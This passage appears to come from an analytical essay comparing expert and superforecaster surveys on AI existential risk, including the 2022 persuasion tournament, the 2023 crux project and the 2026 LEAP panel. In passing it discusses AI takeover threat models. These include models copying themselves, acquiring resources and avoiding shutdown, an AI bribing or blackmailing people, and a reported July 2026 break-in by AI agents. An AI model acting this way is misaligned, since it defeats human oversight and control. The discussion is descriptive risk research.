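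The team also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Women, industry researchers and authors with at least 1,000 citations were under-represented. This is less of a concern because industry and academic researchers gave the same median, and highly cited authors were about as likely as everyone else to give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded somewhat less often and gave a higher median, 10%, so a more representative sample might have been slightly more worried.

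Researchers who respond may still differ in opinion from those who don't, even if the two groups are similar in age, job and country. Some researchers refuse to take part because they object to such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Two of the twelve who replied wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common that objection is.

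A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, provides an outside check. It went to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016, and about 20% responded. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, so the median may be somewhat lower in another sample, though still far from zero.

Distortions can be much larger when people attend an event because of its topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The wording and date also differed from those of the AI Impacts survey, but self-selection probably accounts for much of the gap between the results. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario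 Analysis* (2026), raises a different worry, that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

About 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the broad question on HLMI, or more than 1,500 published AI researchers, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, it would still be true that some AI researchers take it seriously.

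### Does 5% mean 5%?

People seldom have to distinguish between a chance of one in a thousand and one in a million. A respondent who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write 5% because it seems small.

Karger and colleagues, who ran the forecasting tournament described next, found evidence for this when they also questioned college graduates about the risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other graduates'. A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

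Grace doubts that the AI researchers' answers would change this easily. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. Researchers who have thought a lot about AI have probably come across other small risks as a result, yet they don't give lower estimates than the rest. Even if the lightning example does lower estimates, the lower ones aren't necessarily more accurate.

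Her point about whole numbers addresses rounding well, but not the possibility that many people have no settled probability and make one up from whatever the question suggests. A percentage box suggests numbers between 1 and 100, and a mention of a lightning strike suggests very long odds. The three extinction questions all asked for a probability in the usual way, so their agreement on 5% to 10% doesn't show how people would answer the lightning version. Giving a random half of the next survey's respondents the lightning version would settle much of this and cost almost nothing.

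Until someone does, the surveys are better evidence about the ranking of opinions than about the level of risk. They show that concern is common among AI researchers and that opinions differ widely, but a policymaker can't use them to decide whether to plan for 5% or 0.5%. Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, instead of acting on the exact numbers. She also concedes that it's unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind, since some wrote about other outcomes when they had the chance.

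### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Asking people for probabilities doesn't show why they gave those answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts what they believed about advanced AI and how well they knew the ideas behind the warnings about it. Most were academics, and about ten were safety researchers.

Among respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The alignment problem was more familiar, though a third of respondents knew no more than its name.

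Their beliefs fell into two loose clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that could develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. The clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

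People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

That is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of that correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and are very worried. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship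 programme that funded the study.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Some read Russell's case for concern or another warning about technology, while others read a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the study found no clear difference between the passages. Only 87 people reached the final part, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a literature. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for sceptics' doubts, a good summary of the argument should have shifted at least some of them.

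## The forecasters who debated for months and did not converge

The people in Field's experiment had only a few minutes to change their minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gave people four months and paid them to persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, few of whom changed their minds.

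### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 172 questions on threats such as nuclear war, disease, climate change and AI. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they could read another team's summary of the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so it paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and correctly predicting what other participants would forecast, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

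| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (AI experts for the AI columns) | 12% | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 9% | 1% |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The estimates for AI are much lower than those for all causes combined, and the two are easy to confuse. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and in percentage points the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the gap may be due to general pessimism.

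The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no result would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried the others would be. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would also make unremarkable forecasts about the next few years.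 Overestimating other people's worry is stronger evidence, because it suggests that these participants mostly talk to people who agree with them.

Some participants had a simpler explanation, which was the format of the debate. They had argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled that feedback often took so long, more than a week, that they had forgotten the details by the time it came. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside many other questions, was enough for people new to the arguments about AI.

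### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and only one main question. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the project can show whether the gap between the groups shrank, but not how common either view is.

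Participants had one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also debated on a private forum, and most of the sceptics attended sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
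|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic was still below the least worried member of the other group.

The debate accounts for little of even the small movement in the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which the project counted separately. The project counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at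 least a million years. Permanent disempowerment without such a collapse would not have qualified. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how likely either group thought a takeover was.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used. The sceptics had read the case for concern and could repeat it, but still put the risk at around one in a thousand. This is better evidence than Field's experiment that unfamiliarity isn't the main reason for scepticism, at least among people like these.

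An audience at Harvard University reacted differently in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after hearing Nate Soares, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved up one band, to 60–80%.

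| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, and the people who already knew the subject well hardly changed theirs. That fits the institute's result, since hearing an argument again wouldn't move people it had already persuaded. It doesn't show that the newcomers' estimates became more accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by Kestin and Soares, only one side had a speaker at the event, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard. The second survey also came straight after the event, so we don't know whether the change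 lasted. The drop among the experts comes from two people.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The institute had hoped to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. Even if the two groups couldn't agree in 2023, they might agree on what would bring them together by 2030. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

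For each possible event *C*, such as a war between major powers, participants gave the probability that it would happen by 2030 and their estimate of existential catastrophe, *U*, if it did. Their estimate if it didn't happen then follows from

$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(U\mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks a certain event has a 35% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower it to 15.7% if the event doesn't happen. An event is a good crux for one person if it could plausibly go either way and would move their estimate a lot. For two people who disagree, a good crux is an event whose outcome should, on average, leave their estimates closer together once they learn it.

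The best crux of the second kind was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents has made this much less hypothetical, though it may not meet the test. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

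Rosenberg and colleagues examine the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The institute combined these into about 22% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The gap they should expect after 2030 is then

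$$0.22\times 30.3+0.78\times 19.2\approx 21.6 \text{ points}$$

That is about one point less than in 2023, or roughly 5% of the gap. (The institute's own figure is 5.35%, from a score that measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

If evaluators did find these dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree by more percentage points, because Yael's estimate would jump and Blake's would barely move. Their estimates would get closer only if evaluators found no such abilities and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance of happening. Some concerned participants would find the discovery reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

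The score is low partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think they have a good chance of soon putting it at 10%. Even a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1% would account for the whole 0.1%. So people with very low estimates can have strong cruxes only if the events are very unlikely. The score also covers only one question at a time, and the institute didn't ask what people would think if several alarming things happened together. The 5% figure therefore understates how much the disagreement could narrow by 2030. For one other pair, the same question would have closed 23% of the gap.

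Many events that dominate public debate would hardly have changed either group's estimate of the risk. Faster economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models made no difference to the median member of either group. The median concerned participant would have put the risk at 20% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and at 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems, which, judging by these answers, should have changed both groups' estimates very little.

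Each group would learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. The sceptics' best crux was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would have dropped to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have moved. This crux was likely to widen the gap between the groups, because the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

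All of this relies on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there are signs that they don't. One question was about two AI incidents before 2030 that killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour on a slightly different version, the answer was 17%, which is lower than the estimate if nothing had happened. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet attention from policymakers was the main reason they gave for lowering them that spring.

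### What they disagree about

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next, and how fast.

The sceptics expected a long delay between AI that beats people at most mental work and AI that could overpower them. They compared it to self-driving cars, where learning to handle the last few difficult situations took far longer than early progress suggested. They also thought power in the physical world would require robots, which have lagged behind, and that companies take years to adopt new tools. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that an AI without a body could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

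The sceptics argued that few of the countless goals an AI system could have would call for wiping out humanity. One thought that a system might just as easily spend all its time on pure mathematics. They accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but had not seen it shown to be likely, and they thought deception and violence would often do a system more harm than good. The concerned group thought this missed the point, because a system could harm people as a side effect of using up resources, whatever its final goal. They also doubted that training on human data would help much, since a system can imitate human behaviour without sharing the thinking behind it.

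Both groups also acknowledged that killing every human would be difficult. To see how much this difficulty affected their estimates, the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The sceptics' figure is around ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors matters a lot to their forecast. But the groups still differ 32-fold on this question, and the difficulty of killing people in remote places can't explain that gap.

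The sceptics had more faith in people's ability to respond. They expected smaller incidents to lead to tighter rules. Their median estimate of the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned participants thought competition would push companies and governments to cut corners.

The underlying disagreement was about which kinds of reasoning to trust. The sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely steps and doubted that theories about unprecedented events would prove correct. The concerned group, like Soares, thought survival required many steps to go right. They took as precedent the many species that died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion produced arguments but almost no new evidence about AI, so it was unlikely to change which kind of reasoning people trusted. I think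 this explains why they didn't converge better than stubbornness does.

### Similar danger, centuries apart

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These were human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale of how people rate their lives.

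| Median probability of at least one such outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent with each other.)

The two groups nearly agree about the danger over a thousand years. The concerned participants expect most of it to arrive this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next ten centuries. The median date for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future is 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

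This agreement deserves limited weight. No one has shown that they can forecast questions like these with any accuracy even a few decades ahead, and most research on superforecasters covers periods of up to two years. The question about displacement is also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would include people following the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or people gradually merging with machines, neither of which need be a disaster.

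The timing still matters a great deal for policy. If the danger is centuries away, people have time to learn from smaller failures, and much of today's safety research may be useless by then. They may not have that time if the danger arrives around 2045. But some sceptics didn't take their low estimates as a reason to relax. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", and so called for the same policy response.

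### Can a track record decide it?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, so it was possible to check which of the two groups had been right more often on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes of the Olympiad and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the experts 24.6%.

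Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters from either group also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

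The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. However, the scores were based on only 38 questions on several subjects, and a larger set about AI alone might show a pattern.

The underestimates have continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd,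 who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But some people with similar views have made the opposite error and overestimated the pace of progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of Carlsmith's more worried reviewers, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have little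 visible effect on economic output and employment by now, as the sceptics' argument about slow adoption would suggest.

These results should lower confidence in the sceptics' dates more than in their view of the danger. Someone who expected AI to take until 2035 to win a mathematics medal, as the median superforecaster did, has good reason to doubt their own forecast of 2450. But nothing in the record so far tests whether capable AI systems will develop dangerous goals, or whether people will stop them if they do. A sceptic could accept all of Todd's corrections, bring their dates forward, and still expect humans to stay in control.

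Better forecasters may not solve this either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, the kind that cruxes depend on.

The next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030, along with nearly all of the cruxes. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much it should count in favour of a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 are clearly more accurate.

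## What expert panels said in 2026

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. To follow opinion more closely, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

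### Who sits on the panel

LEAP started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) breaks down the 277 who answered the second survey: 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. LEAP defines "expert" more broadly than the AI Impacts surveys, where everyone had published AI research. The institute also puts its questions to superforecasters (58 in the second survey) and about 1,000 members of the public.

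In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every expert had the same best guess, their forecasts would still cover a wide range of outcomes.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that asking the same people repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from noise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants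 stayed within one level of their earlier answer, despite nine months of fast progress in AI.

### Catastrophe if progress is slow, and if it is rapid

As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still no more than a good assistant. In the rapid one, it equals or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The bottom row of the table assumes neither scenario and comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

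| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

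The question is about deaths that AI directly causes, whatever the AI system was trying to do and whoever was in charge of it, so these figures are not probabilities of an AI takeover. Deaths from a weapon that a terrorist used AI to make could count, and so could deaths from an accident with an automated system. A takeover that left nearly everyone alive would not count. A panelist's probability of takeover could therefore be higher or lower than their answer here.

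Panelists also disagreed about how much of the risk of catastrophe to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others saw large risks that would exist anyway. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

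The question also leaves out political harms, some of which the experts thought fairly likely. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of much the same catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, more than twice LEAP's 5%. The gap is more likely to come from the choice of experts than from experts becoming less worried, since AI progressed faster over those four years than most of them expected. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to the effective altruism movement, whereas LEAP recruited widely among economists and policy staff.

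The estimates depend much more on which outcome the question describes than on which experts answer it. LEAP's experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, 31 times the 2% they gave the larger catastrophe by the same year. The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, and the public gave it 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

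Some panelists expected disasters of this smaller kind to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, much as Carlsmith did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. (This didn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released them.)

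If panelists were counting on such measures, their 5% estimate partly reflects how well they expected governments to respond. Other experts have less faith in governments. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts to look ahead to 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### When they expect AGI

LEAP's definition of AGI is strict. A commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

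According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly

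$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%$$

and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.) The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

Google DeepMind's leaders expect AGI far sooner. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

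In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders invited to a summit on existential risk also gave early dates for AGI, meaning AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

| Who, and when in 2026 | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 at all |
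| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | The same | 2047, if before 2100 at all |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February | AI that could do over 90% of job roles | 2033 |
| Demis Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Shane Legg, November | "Minimal AGI" | More likely than not before 2028 |

Different definitions explain some of this. "Minimal" suggests a lower bar than LEAP's, and it may take a while for most of a panel to agree that AGI exists. But the safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs, and several of those leaders said this made their dates later. Their date was still 17 years before the LEAP experts', so most of that gap must come from different beliefs about AI progress.

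Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else does, and they also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

So far, though, AI progress has fit the early dates better. LEAP's forecasts of AI's software skills looked low almost immediately. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete with 80% success, based on the hours a human expert would need. When the spring survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

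Which row of the catastrophe table is relevant depends on the date a reader accepts. The panel's own estimates make rapid progress by 2030 unlikely, since the experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the rapid scenario requires physical tasks beyond AGI. A reader who finds Hassabis's dates more believable should give much more weight to the 10% figure. Someone who thought the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get 6% by 2100. One weakness of this approach is that panelists had to imagine a world most of them didn't expect, and people are not very good at predicting how they would judge such a world.

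### Asking people who work on AI risk

The safety leaders were much more worried than LEAP's experts. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 were at least 70%.

The safety leaders' 25% isn't directly comparable with LEAP's 5%. Their question covered any cause, including nuclear war, and it included disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Others counted disempowerment only if human values had lost nearly all influence. The same people might have given a considerably lower answer to LEAP's question.

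Selection must also have affected the results, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom work on reducing it and are unlikely to attend such a summit. Critics of the survey added that the organisers had drawn on one circle within AI safety, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The 59 also included only people who agreed to share their answers publicly.

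On average, even this group leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. By contrast, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. The average answer on misaligned AI may only mean that many respondents think work on it already gets a fair share of the field's resources.

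*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports much higher estimates than LEAP. In the study, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see anonymous feedback from the group and can then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

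Much of that difference comes from the meaning of "catastrophic." In the MIT study, an event qualified as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The closest LEAP question is about an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the MIT figures.

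The MIT experts still look more worried, because their 10% applies to each of 18 risks. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%$$

They overlap a great deal, so this is an illustration and not the experts' view. A race between developers, for example, could lead to both a cyberattack and a concentration of power. Using means instead of medians probably raises the figures too.

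Like the safety leaders, most of these experts had chosen to work on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the 272 had done so for at least two years. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine at a leading AI company. Little of their alarm was specifically about AI taking control. The 24 risks included "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but the experts did not consider it one of the five most severe. When they assumed that governments and organisations would adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality.

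National security professionals are less likely to have been drawn to the subject by worry about AI. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The researchers modeled the survey on a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to weigh the chance that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Respondents estimated the risk of catastrophe and gave the highest risk they would accept. For a majority, the estimate was at or above that limit.

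That majority could include both someone who estimates the risk at one in a thousand and would accept one in a million, and someone who estimates it at 30% and would accept 10%. The result is evidence about whether these professionals find the risk tolerable, which matters for policy, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is. A larger sample reduces only random error, though the foreword presents the sample's size as protection against bias. If worried people were keener to take part, surveying more people wouldn't correct for that.

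The respondents also disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The hope that early failures will serve as warnings depends on this, because a government can't react to a failure that nobody notices.

### When nobody asks for a probability

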